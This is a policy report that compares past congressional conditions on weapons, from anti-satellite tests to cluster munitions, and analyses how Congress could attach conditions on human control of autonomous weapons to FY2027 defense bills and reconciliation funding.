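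Three months later Congress replaced this arrangement with the funding ban. Section 8097 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-190 Joint Resolution* (1985), which Reagan signed on December 19, barred spending on any test of the weapon "against an object in space" until the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted a similar test after October 3, 1985. The ban again depended on the president's certification, but this time of an event that American sensors could detect and that Reagan could not bring about. The Soviet Union had last tested its anti-satellite weapon in 1982 and had then declared a moratorium.

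The Air Force obeyed the ban and looked for tests it could still carry out. It had planned to fire at balloons in low orbit. Instead, on August 22, 1986, it aimed the missile at a star, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AF Tests New Anti-Satellite Weapon With Shot at Star* (1986). A source had told the newspaper earlier that tests within the ban would "maintain at least some momentum for the program". But these tests could not replace one against a real target, which GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program* described as vital. By the end of May 1986, the Air Force had bought 15 development missiles but had hit only one target in space.

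The administration spent 1987 trying to get the ban lifted. *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (White House, 1987) announced plans for three tests against targets in 1988 and complained that Congress demanded realistic testing of every other weapon. It also argued that the Soviet Union would hold off testing for as long as doing so kept the United States from testing. For supporters of the ban, this was a success because neither side was testing.

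Congress renewed the ban for fiscal years 1987 and 1988. In February 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci cancelled the program, citing the test bans as a reason. That spring Representative George Brown proposed making the ban permanent, and the House rejected his amendment by 205 votes to 197, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*. Brown thought that some members disliked a permanent limit, while others saw no need for one after the cancellation or trusted Reagan to negotiate. He also blamed lobbying by the White House, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force. When the ban ended after nearly three years, the department started a new anti-satellite program that all three services would share, rather than reviving the F-15 missile.

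The test ban was not the only cause of the cancellation. Congress had also cut procurement money sharply for 1986 and refused it for 1987 and 1988, so the Air Force could not have bought the missile in quantity even after perfect tests. The Navy, whose ships the missile was supposed to protect, was slow to support it, and several admirals told Congress that ships could already hide from Soviet satellites or jam them. Carlucci, who announced the cancellation, also had a reason to blame Congress for it. But the ban probably contributed, because it kept the Air Force from showing that the missile worked reliably, which would have been its best argument for getting the procurement money back.

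### The MX missile, 1983 to 1985

The MX was an intercontinental missile with ten warheads. Reagan wanted to put 100 MX missiles in silos the Air Force had built for the older Minuteman. Critics thought a Soviet first strike would destroy the missiles in those silos.

Congress first voted on whether the program could move to its next stage. In 1983 it approved flight tests and the work of fitting the missile into the silos, which a speech in the American Presidency Project archive called the "essential first step" toward deploying 100 missiles. In 1984 two House amendments would have denied the program its authorized money. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 631* shows that Representative Nicholas Mavroules's version described the denial as a moratorium on buying missiles, not a unilateral end to the program, which might have made it easier to support.

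The law that passed on October 19, 1984 was milder. Congress provided money for more missiles but restricted its use and required a report from the president. Reagan sent the report on March 4, 1985 and repeated in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on the MX Missile* (1985) that 100 missiles should go into the silos as soon as possible. The White House document *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* asked Congress to remove the restrictions. The House agreed by 217 votes to 210, with 61 Democrats in favor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210*. The vote released $1.5 billion for 21 missiles, about $71 million each. The restrictions had given opponents another chance to stop the money.

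A cap on deployment was more effective. In May 1985 the Senate voted 78 to 20 for a limit of 50 missiles, and Congress enacted a version that allowed no more than 50 in Minuteman silos at a time. The Air Force could still buy extra missiles for flight tests and as spares. On August 8 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said Congress might be persuaded to allow more as early as the next year, if the Air Force made the silos harder to destroy. Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, answered that "the 50-missile cap is permanent", the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. By September Weinberger had written to Aspin that the Pentagon had "no problem" with the cut from 100 to 50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

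Congress would not pay for more than 50 MX missiles unless Reagan found somewhere other than the silos to put them, so he chose trains, the Los Angeles Times reported in *President Backs MX Deployment on Roving Trains*. By 1989 the Air Force had 50 MX missiles in operation, all in fixed silos, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The ICBM Problem Rolls On*. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the train plan in 1991 as the Cold War ended, and the force never grew beyond 50.

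Congress therefore limited Reagan to half the missiles he wanted, but the program was already losing support. An officer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?* blamed voters' worries about the budget deficit, which affected even members who normally backed the Pentagon. Opposition to the missile had also grown with each vote. The cap turned this loss of support into a fixed limit that the administration could raise only through a new law.

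### Nuclear tests, 1992

Congress put the limit on nuclear tests in the annual act that funds the Department of Energy and federal water projects, because the department develops and tests the warheads. The House committee's bill contained a one-year moratorium. The White House objected in its *Statement of Administration Policy* that the moratorium would postpone safety improvements to the weapons. Senator Mark Hatfield then offered a longer and more detailed plan, co-sponsored by Senators George Mitchell, James Exon, Carl Levin and Paul Wellstone, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate adopted it by 68 votes to 26 on August 3, 1992, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*.

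The final text is section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992), which Bush signed on October 2. It starts with a funding condition: "Hereafter, funds made available by this Act or any other Act" could pay for a nuclear test only if the section permitted it. The rules changed over time:

- From October 1992 through June 1993, no underground tests at all.
- From July 1993 through September 1996, up to 15 tests, with no more than five in any reporting period. The president first had to send Congress an annual report and then wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a joint resolution of disapproval.
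- After September 30, 1996, no tests unless another country tested after that date, in which case the prohibition would end.

Most of the 15 tests had to serve safety and could only involve warheads fitted with modern safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. In each period, the president could use one test to check a weapon's reliability if he certified that the test was vital and Congress did not object. He could also let Britain conduct one test, which counted toward the limit. The 90 days did not include adjournments of more than three days, such as the August recess.

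Bush signed the act despite his administration's objections. The act funded the Energy Department and the water projects of the Army Corps of Engineers (Bush, 1992, *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*). A veto would have held up that money a month before a presidential election.

The United States had conducted its last test on September 23, a week before the moratorium began. Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, extended the moratorium that July and never used any of the 15 tests. His administration signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which ended the American prohibition under the 1992 clause. Even so, the United States conducted no nuclear tests for at least three decades after 1992. Congress kept that clause in permanent law, ordering it moved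 to a different part of the US Code in 2003 and rewording it in 2013, according to notes republished by CustomsMobile.

The statute forced the first pause, but it does not explain why the United States still did not test after 1998. Presidents chose not to, and the weapons laboratories learned to maintain warheads with computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. Even in 1992 there was other pressure for a pause. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, wanted a moratorium, and 52 senators had co-sponsored a test ban by the beginning of July, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Section 507 did change the default. The laboratories had been able to continue testing unless someone stopped them, but now a president who wanted to test had to make a public case first, and Clinton could continue the pause without asking Congress for anything.

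### Research on low-yield warheads, 1993 to 2003

A year later Congress restricted weapons work at a much earlier stage. Some planners had become interested in very small nuclear warheads after the Gulf War. The House Armed Services Committee argued that such warheads would "blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear conflict" and that precise conventional weapons made small nuclear ones less useful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads*. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994, which became law on November 30, 1993, therefore banned research and development that could lead to the production of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. The ban is known as Spratt-Furse after its sponsors, Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse.

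Spratt-Furse stated a policy, but it also directly prohibited the Energy Secretary from conducting the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives* notes that this prohibition did not involve funding. It had no end date, so it did not need renewing.

The main evidence that the ban worked comes from officials who wanted to remove it. In March 2003 the Pentagon complained that the law had "negatively affected" its efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction (Kucia, *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research*). In a Senate debate that May, a speaker said that keeping a ban on development would prolong its "chilling effect" (Congressional Record, 2003). Energy Department officials also said that the ban had kept scientists from advancing their research (Arms Control Association, *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*). They were arguing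 for repeal and may have exaggerated, but if they were right, the ban discouraged scientists from starting work that an outsider could hardly have detected. The law's phrase "could lead to" probably contributed, since a cautious lawyer could apply it to almost any early study.

By 2003 President George W. Bush wanted the ban repealed, and his party controlled both chambers of Congress. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy tried to save it on the Senate floor, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*. The Congressional Record shows that Spratt himself told the House that the administration had "basically won that argument" and that both chambers' bills already allowed research. Bush signed the repeal on November 24, six days before the ban's tenth anniversary. The same act authorized up to $6 million for an initiative that could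 begin work on the kind of warheads the ban had covered.

The repeal still prohibited the Energy Secretary from starting engineering development, when a design becomes a real weapon, unless Congress specifically authorized it. This moved the limit from early research, which is hard to see, to a step that needs a budget request and a formal decision.

### Transfers of cluster munitions, since 2007

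Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Those that fail to explode on landing can kill civilians years later. In December 2007 Congress used the fiscal year 2008 appropriations act to block military aid, export licenses, sales and transfers involving cluster munitions unless at least 99 percent of their bomblets worked. The recipient also had to agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets and not where civilians were known to be present. Congress has repeated the limit in later acts. Some versions allow no more than 1 percent unexploded bomblets "across the range of intended operational environments", which makes it harder to meet the standard with tests on ideal ground.

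The clause restricts what the United States gives or sells to other countries, not what its own forces use. In 2008 the Pentagon separately adopted a 1 percent limit for its own forces, to take effect after 2018. That limit was only department policy, and the Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017. Congress kept renewing the limit on transfers, which was law.

The transfer limit did not stop President Biden from deciding in July 2023 to send Ukraine cluster artillery shells. The Pentagon put the failure rate of their bomblets at up to 2.35 percent, more than twice the limit. Biden relied on a provision of foreign aid law that lets a president set such restrictions aside when national security requires it. Ukraine was short of ordinary shells, and the United States had large stocks of cluster shells that its own forces rarely used. Within a week the House voted 276 to 147 against an amendment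 to block the transfer.

The limit also depends on a failure rate that the parties can dispute. The Congressional Research Service has noted that manufacturers claimed rates of 2 to 5 percent for some bomblets, while people who clear them after wars often reported 10 to 30 percent. Soft ground, trees and long storage can raise the rate. Members of Congress can easily see a transfer, but they have to rely mostly on the Defense Department's tests to know whether the munition meets the standard.

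The limit has probably prevented some exports of cluster munitions, but so have other pressures. More than 100 countries have joined a 2008 treaty banning these weapons, which reduced the number of possible buyers and made sales embarrassing for the rest.

### Why conditions held or lapsed

The table compares the five cases on whether anyone could see a breach, whether the military had an alternative, whether Congress had to renew the condition, and what else could explain the result. For the MX, it covers the cap, not the earlier holds.

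| Condition | Visible breach? | Alternative for the military? | Renewal needed? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite test ban | Yes, sensors can track a hit in orbit | Partial: shots at stars, and ways to hide ships | Yes, each year | Procurement cuts, weak Navy support, Soviet moratorium |
| MX cap | Yes, anyone with access or satellites can count missiles in silos | Yes: submarines, older missiles, plans for trains | No | Deficit, falling support, vulnerable silos |
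| Nuclear test limits | Yes, seismic stations detect explosions | Partial: existing warheads, later computer models | No, but a foreign test could end the ban | End of the Cold War, Russian wishes, Clinton's policy |
| Low-yield research ban | Rarely | Yes: existing warheads and precise conventional weapons | No | Little demand in the 1990s |
| Cluster munition limit | The transfer is visible, the failure rate only through tests | Usually: other munitions | Yes, in appropriations acts | Treaty ban and fewer buyers |

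The three conditions whose breach would have been easy to see all held. While they were in force, no administration hit a satellite, put a 51st MX missile in a silo or exploded a nuclear device. Visibility helped because members of Congress would have known about a breach, and officials could not easily have claimed that a forbidden act was something else. The star test was an attempt to work around the ban, but everyone could see that it was not a test against an object in space.

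The low-yield research ban is a partial exception. Outsiders could not easily see a breach, but the laboratories seem to have obeyed the ban anyway, perhaps because many of their employees follow legal advice and have little reason to risk their careers for a study. Their compliance is hard to prove, since the absence of a publicly known breach could mean that none occurred or that none came to light.

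Conditions were easier to accept when the military had alternatives to the restricted weapons. The Navy could maneuver to avoid Soviet satellites, and the nuclear force still had submarines and older missiles. The United States set aside its limit on cluster munitions when Ukraine needed shells quickly and the usual alternative was running out. This is only one case, but it suggests that conditions are least secure in wartime, when the department most wants what they forbid.

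Whether a condition had to be renewed mattered less than one might expect. The anti-satellite ban needed a new vote each year but lasted long enough for the Pentagon to cancel the program. The Spratt-Furse ban on research was permanent, but its opponents found a majority to repeal it in 2003, after ten years. The United States continued to refrain from nuclear tests after the condition restricting them had ended. A temporary condition can have lasting effects if it gives officials time to cancel a program, build an alternative or get used to the restriction.

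The main reason for caution is that something other than the conditions may have caused these outcomes. Congress rarely limits a weapon that everyone wants, so weak support can lead both to a condition on a weapon and to the weapon's decline. The choice of cases also makes the record look better than it is, because people mostly remember the conditions that passed Congress. Many proposed limits never became law, such as the two House amendments against the MX in 1984. The cases show that Congress can stop a visible activity when the politics are favorable, but not how often it would succeed when they are unfavorable.

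Those circumstances are less favorable to limits on autonomous weapons in 2026. The administration has asked for a very large increase in spending on these weapons, and the war in Ukraine has persuaded many officers that drones need to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators. A remotely controlled drone can't replace an autonomous one when that link is cut. For other missions, such as striking a fixed building that an operator chose in advance, the department would lose little if a condition required a person to choose the target. A narrow condition on weapons that select people as targets could therefore meet less resistance than a general one.

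### Counting missiles and inspecting software

The comparison with autonomous weapons is weakest on visibility. An inspector could count MX missiles by looking into silos, but counting drones would not reveal whether a person must approve each target. Two drones with the same cameras, computers and explosives could differ only in a setting that lets one choose its own targets. An engineer or operator may be able to change that setting in minutes, even after Congress has paid for the drone and the military has fielded it.

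People can check the failure rates of cluster munitions by counting unexploded bomblets on the ground. Even after an attack, it is harder to check whether a person or the software chose the target, because the decision leaves no similar trace unless the weapon recorded it and someone kept the record. The computer that investigators recovered after the Zaporizhzhia strike could not by itself show which had chosen the target.

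A condition modeled on the MX cap, such as "no more than 50 autonomous drones", would therefore be almost impossible to check from outside. The department could comply by switching most of its drones to a mode that requires approval, then switch them back in a war. Expansion would also be easier than it was with the MX, because the department might need only a software update to turn thousands of drones into autonomous weapons, while the Air Force would have needed more missiles, crews and silos to exceed its cap.

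The White House argued in 1987 that a treaty could not easily define an anti-satellite weapon, because systems built for other purposes, such as the Soviet missile defense interceptors around Moscow, could also destroy satellites. Congress did not need a general definition because its condition named one American program and one event, a test against an object in space.

Congress could do the same for autonomous weapons by regulating decisions about them instead of their settings. Before a weapon with a new autonomous mode reaches the troops, somebody normally has to pay for the work, test the weapon, approve it and order it into service. These steps, which include the two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, leave contracts, test reports and signatures that auditors and congressional staff can examine. Basumallik and colleagues describe an FY2025 NDAA requirement that the defense committees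 receive annual reports, through December 31, 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A program's secrecy would not by itself prevent oversight, because the committees can receive classified information.

The law that banned anti-satellite tests also contains a model for a condition on autonomous weapons. A separate section barred the Pentagon from buying or assembling the Bigeye, a chemical bomb, until 60 days after the Secretary of Defense had reported what the bomb had to do, how it performed against each criterion in operational tests, and which failures the department would accept. A similar clause for a drone could require results from tests in its autonomous mode, including how often it chose the wrong target and whether it stopped when communications failed. Members of Congress would not need to inspect the software themselves, but they would depend on honest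 testing, as they do with cluster munitions.

The 2003 compromise on low-yield warheads supports the same approach. Engineering development is easier to observe than research, and Congress can refuse to authorize it. For autonomous weapons, a condition on fielding would be easier to enforce than a ban on research into target selection, because much of that research also applies to weapons that a person controls.

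This approach also has gaps. A condition that refers to "approval under Directive 3000.09" could become much weaker if a new version of the directive drops the review, so the statute would have to define the approval itself. A service could also keep a new mode out of the reports by judging that its weapon needs no senior review. Engineers who update a drone every few weeks could make a large change in steps that are each too small to require a new review. A condition would therefore have to treat the first use of an autonomous mode as a new fielding decision, even if the drone had been in service for years.

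A unit that switches modes during a battle is the hardest case, because it may do so without any decision in Washington. Logs in the weapon could show when the switch happened and who ordered it, but only if the designers built them in, they survived the attack, and the department was required to keep them.

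## Getting a condition enacted and making it reach the money

A condition has no effect until Congress enacts it, and even then it may cover the wrong account. Sponsors have to find a bill that is likely to become law and identify which law will fund the weapon. Both tasks were hard for fiscal year 2027. By early December 2026, six months after the first committee votes, Congress had enacted neither an NDAA nor a defense appropriations act. The administration had also requested nearly all of its new drone money through reconciliation, where policy conditions rarely survive.

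### Choosing a bill to carry the condition

A member of Congress who wants full control over the text can introduce a stand-alone bill, which can define autonomous weapons carefully, apply to every account and last until Congress repeals it. But nothing else depends on its passage. Party leaders can decline to give it floor time, opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 votes to end debate, and the president can veto it without losing anything he wants. Such bills are often most useful as drafts that sponsors later try to attach to a larger bill.

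Larger conditions usually go in the NDAA. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members expect it to contain hundreds of policy provisions. But many others also want to use it, so the final text depends on a long negotiation.

An appropriations act gives sponsors more leverage because the department cannot operate for long without one. The 1992 limits on nuclear testing became law as part of an appropriations act, over the administration's objections. But both chambers restrict what members may write into appropriations bills.

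A continuing resolution can also carry a condition. Congress put the 1985 ban on anti-satellite tests in one that funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year. A short-term resolution normally continues the previous year's terms, so existing conditions stay in force, but negotiators must add any new one specifically. Leaders usually resist additions because each one can lose votes when a shutdown is days away.

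In early December, Democrats were trying to add a condition to the next stopgap funding bill. Senator Tim Kaine was preparing language that would block money for offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorized them, while still funding the protection of American troops, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Democrats had leverage because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that withholding votes to force such a limit did not appear to have widespread support. If members hesitate to risk a shutdown over a war, they are unlikely to risk one over limits on autonomous weapons.

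The stopgap funding law in force until December 11 incidentally limits autonomous weapons. Section 102 bars the Pentagon from starting new programs, producing items it has not produced before and raising production rates above the 2026 level, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). This stops new drone programs whether or not the drones are autonomous, and the restriction ends once full-year funding begins.

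### What the rules allow in an appropriations bill

House Rule XXI bars provisions that change existing law from general appropriations bills. Members call including such provisions "legislating on an appropriations bill". The rule keeps policy with the committees that specialize in it and makes it harder to hold up funding over a policy dispute. Any member can enforce the rule by raising a point of order, a formal objection that the chair rules on.

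For many decades the House has allowed one kind of clause, called a limitation, on the reasoning that Congress does not have to fund everything it has authorized and so may refuse to fund part of it. A limitation may only refuse funding, and it may cover only the money in the bill, for the period when that money is available. It may not give officials new duties or require them to make decisions that existing law does not already require. The rule also expressly excludes a clause that makes funding depend on information existing law does not require.

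Small changes in wording can therefore decide whether a member may offer an amendment on the House floor:

- "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to procure the X drone" is a proper limitation. It names one program and refuses to pay for it.
- "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to field the X drone until the Secretary certifies that it has passed realistic tests" is open to objection, unless another law already requires that certification.
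- "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to field a weapon that selects people as targets without further intervention by an operator" is doubtful. Somebody would have to decide which weapons fit the description. Directive 3000.09 already makes officials do something similar, but the directive is not a statute, so the sponsor might lose the argument.

As a result, a severe condition is easier to offer than a mild one. A flat ban can be in order, while a hold, a certification or a notice-and-wait clause usually needs special permission. A member who would be satisfied with a test report may therefore end up proposing to cancel the drone. The rules also favor clauses that name a program over clauses that describe a feature, which creates a difficulty when the member's concern is the feature.

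Senate Rule XVI similarly bars general legislation in amendments to appropriations bills, along with new spending restrictions that start or stop when some event happens. A clause containing "until the Secretary certifies" is therefore open to challenge in the Senate too. If the House has already legislated on the subject in its bill, a senator can claim that an amendment is germane to the House text, and the Senate decides that question by majority vote. Suspending the rule requires a two-thirds vote.

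Neither rule applies unless a member raises a point of order, and the House often waives its own. Before a major bill reaches the floor, the House usually adopts a resolution from its Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate and can protect the bill's text from points of order. The Appropriations Committee can therefore write conditions that a member could not add later on the floor. Its FY2027 defense bill funds the $1 billion request for a new class of battleship but requires the Navy secretary to certify that the ship's combat system is mature, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Add Restrictions And Reporting Requirement To Battleship, Reject Cut*. The committee rejected an amendment by Representative Betty McCollum to remove the $1 billion. Its willingness to impose a condition on a weapon it would not cut is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar condition on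 drones. The time to ask for one is while the subcommittee is drafting the bill, months before the floor debate.

The House does not treat a continuing resolution as a general appropriations bill, so Rule XXI's ban on legislating does not apply to it, and the only obstacles to including policy provisions are political.

### What the FY2027 appropriations texts contain

Sections 8026 through 8144 of H.R. 9495, the FY2027 defense appropriations bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), contain dozens of conditions on subjects from ball bearings to F-35 engines, but none limits autonomous weapons. The closest is section 8141, which withholds all of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's money in the bill until 15 days after the Secretary of Defense gives the defense committees "a detailed execution plan". The section does not require the plan to cover human judgment, testing or targets,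 so the Secretary can release the money with a plan that lists only contracts and delivery dates.

Section 8141 also exempts the group from another section of the bill, which normally forbids the department to buy equipment for operational use with research money, except for development and testing. The group could therefore use research money to buy drones for troops. After 15 days' notice, it could also transfer the money to other accounts, where it would merge with the funds already there. The bill gives the group more freedom than an ordinary research program but requires a plan and a short wait.

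Section 8072 of H.R. 9495 forbids using the bill's money for the research, development, testing, procurement or deployment of nuclear-armed missile interceptors. Appropriators could write an equally short ban on funding a named autonomous weapon.

Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee released their draft in mid-November. Press coverage has focused on its amounts, such as the $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems that MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. The coverage does not show whether any of the draft's general provisions restrict autonomous weapons.

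### How provisions disappear in negotiations, and appear

When the House and Senate pass different texts, a formal conference committee can reconcile them, but the rules of both chambers discourage it from adding subjects that neither text contained. In several recent years, leaders of the Armed Services committees have instead negotiated the NDAA informally and put the result into a new bill, which frees them from the conference rules.

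A provision that appears in only one chamber's version of the bill is the easiest to lose. Negotiators can drop it, trade it for something else or reduce it to a reporting requirement. Members then vote on the whole package, normally without a chance to amend it, so nobody has to vote publicly against the provision. Sponsors can improve its chances by getting the same words into both versions, or by winning a recorded floor vote that their negotiators can point to.

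The FY2027 clauses on human judgment have neither advantage. They are in the Senate committee's version, where Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The full Senate has never voted on that version.

Negotiations can also produce a condition that neither chamber proposed. In January 2026, the Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, was about to buy its first large MQ-9B drones. House and Senate negotiators added a ban on arming the drones to the department's compromise spending bill, though the ban was in neither the House bill nor the Senate draft, according to Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* (2026). The Coast Guard had shared no plans to arm the drones. An aide described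 the ban as a way to keep the status quo, which probably made it easy to accept.

The first version mistakenly covered funds "in this Act or any other act" and did not mention Homeland Security, so it would also have stopped the Pentagon from buying armed long-range drones. The leaders of neither party had wanted that. Someone noticed the mistake after the House had passed the package, and the House changed the text by unanimous consent to cover only money for Homeland Security "in this or any prior Act".

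### The FY2027 bills from June to December

The two committees finished their NDAA texts in early June, the House committee by 44 votes to 12 and the Senate committee by 18 to 9. The bills then slowed down:

- June 24: The House Appropriations Committee approved H.R. 9495 on a party-line vote of 34 to 27.
- July 14: The Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debating its NDAA, ten votes short of the 60 it needed. It has not taken the bill up since.
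- July 22: The House passed its NDAA. Greenberg Traurig gives the vote as 216 to 212, while other accounts give 219 to 206.
- September 2: President Trump signed the stopgap that lasts through December 11.
- November 3: Democrats won majorities in both chambers for the next Congress.
- November 9: The outgoing Congress returned for its final session, with Republicans still in control.

Both versions of the House vote are close, though the bill had passed in committee by more than three to one. The Senate never began debate, so senators outside the Armed Services Committee have had no chance to amend the NDAA on the floor, whether to strengthen the human-judgment provisions or to remove them.

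Staff of the two Armed Services committees were still negotiating a compromise in early December. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) described a working draft and key lawmakers' growing worry that the NDAA could fail for the first time in decades because of divisions over the Iran war and the size of the budget. Negotiators were considering attaching the NDAA to the next stopgap funding bill, which some appropriations leaders opposed. That would tie the NDAA to a bill Congress urgently needs to pass, but it would also give negotiators a reason to remove any provision that might lose votes for the stopgap.

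The spending bills were further behind. None of the 12 annual appropriations bills had become law by November 30, IBTimes UK reported. The House had passed three and the Senate none. As of mid-November, the defense bill was not among the three. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, expected a stopgap "until sometime in February or March". The White House preferred an end date of March 31. On December 3, The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) still listed the funding deadline and the defense policy bill as unresolved.

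Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their provisions, and Democratic committee leaders would decide what to keep. Adam Smith is in line to chair House Armed Services and Jack Reed to chair Senate Armed Services. Smith has said that oversight of the department will be his top priority. Ernst, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and questioned the department about Directive 3000.09 in May, is leaving the Senate.

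The election makes a condition easier to draft and get through committee, but Democrats still lack the votes to enact one alone. As of November 12 they had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 Senate seats. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. A condition Trump opposes would therefore need Republican votes or have to be part of a bill he is unwilling to veto.

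The risk that the Pentagon will be funded by a year-long continuing resolution, a stopgap spending law, has risen, according to The Legal 500. Fiscal year 2025 was the first that the military spent entirely under one, the Senate Appropriations Committee notes. If that happens again in FY2027, clauses that exist only in that year's appropriations bills, including the hold on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, will not take effect unless negotiators write them into the resolution.

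### The drone money outside the annual bill

Published figures for the FY2027 defense budget seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different parts of it. The request of about $1.5 trillion combines roughly $1.14 trillion in regular annual funding with $350 billion through reconciliation. The NDAA versions cover the $1.14 trillion. The House appropriations bill provides less, $1.072 trillion, because other bills fund military construction and nuclear warheads.

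The $53.6 billion reconciliation request for Drone Dominance and Ernst's $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group probably describe largely the same money. The House committee provided the group $1 billion in the annual bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Adding that to the $53.6 billion gives $54.6 billion, which rounds to Ernst's figure. A Breaking Defense report, relayed by UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*, also lists most of the group's work among the programs that the administration meant to fund through reconciliation.

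Senate appropriators want to move some of this money into the annual bill. They shifted nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request to regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, and their draft gives the group $3 billion. MeriTalk calls the $3 billion "additional", so the group's total could be higher. The bill's total almost exactly matches the president's request, which means the committee cut other items to make room.

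Suppose the final appropriations act says that none of the funds "made available by this Act" may be used to field a drone that selects people as targets. The table shows how much of the money for this one effort the clause would cover. The middle row assumes that Congress passes a $60 billion reconciliation bill, the size in the House budget resolution, and cuts the drone request proportionally to about $9.2 billion ($53.6 billion × 60 ÷ 350).

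| Reconciliation bill | Drone money in it | Share covered if the annual act provides $1 billion | Share covered if it provides $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full $350 billion | $53.6 billion | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| $60 billion | $9.2 billion | 9.8% | 24.6% |
| None | $0 | 100% | 100% |

Assuming the full reconciliation bill and the House figure, more than 98 percent of the money would fall outside the clause. The department could comply fully and still field the drones with reconciliation funds.

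The last row was the most likely one in early December. A reconciliation bill requires both chambers to agree on the same budget resolution. The House adopted its resolution on July 22 by 216 votes to 214, but the Senate had not adopted one. Hegseth said in October that he would keep pushing for at least $350 billion "regardless of what happens in the midterms". Jewish Insider judged it unlikely that Congress could pass the bill before Republicans lose their majorities.

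If reconciliation fails, a clause limited to "this Act" would cover all the new money, but there would be far less of it. Michael has said that the department might then favor cheaper autonomous weapons over more elaborate systems, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. The Army, Navy and Air Force could buy such weapons with money from their own accounts. A condition on the weapon would cover those purchases whichever office paid, unlike a condition on "funds for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group."

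### Why reconciliation resists policy conditions

The reconciliation process makes it difficult to put the condition in the reconciliation bill itself. A budget resolution sets how much each committee's part of the bill may add to the deficit, and the committees write legislation to fit. The Armed Services committees write the defense part, so conditions that appropriators have written into the annual appropriations bill do not automatically carry over. The Senate can then pass the reconciliation bill by simple majority because debate time is limited.

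The Senate limits what a bill using this shortcut can contain through the Byrd rule, section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous". Under the two most relevant tests, a provision fails if it does not change spending or revenue, or if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. If the chair upholds the objection, the provision comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

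A rule that an operator must approve each target would almost certainly fail. It might have no measurable cost, and any cost it did have, such as for extra radios or operators, would be incidental to a rule about the use of force. A reporting requirement has the same problem. Sponsors who had 60 votes to save such a clause could pass it in an ordinary bill.

A drafter might do better by defining what the money buys. The bill could provide "$10 billion for drones that require an operator's approval before each engagement". The sponsor would argue that the approval requirement is a term of the spending, because the Byrd rule counts changes in spending that result from changes in its terms. An opponent would answer that the bill spends $10 billion with or without the requirement, so its only real effect is on policy. The Senate parliamentarian's advice to the chair on this question is hard to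 predict. Even if the clause survived, it would cover only that $10 billion. In a reconciliation bill, a committee can reliably control only the amount, since a smaller sum for drones clearly affects the budget.

Reconciliation also lets a majority pass funding without the minority's votes, so the minority has little to trade for a condition. House appropriators from the president's own party have objected to funding defense this way. In their report, they called it "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in annual bills. They were defending their committee's role, but if they succeed, more drone money will go through bills to which Congress can attach conditions.

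### Wording that reaches other laws

An ordinary law can put a condition on reconciliation money after Congress has provided it. H.R. 9495 already does this with the 2025 reconciliation law, Public Law 119-21. Section 8129 requires yearly spending plans and quarterly reports on that law's defense money until it is gone. Section 8138 bars the department from moving the money into certain construction projects. Other sections use broader phrases, and the wording determines how much money a clause covers. The table gives the most likely reading of each phrase in an FY2027 act, assuming a new reconciliation law follows later in the same fiscal year and provides money for that year.

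| Wording | Unspent money from the 2025 law | Money from a later 2027 law |
|---|---|---|
| "this Act" | No | No |
| "this or any prior Act" | Yes | No |
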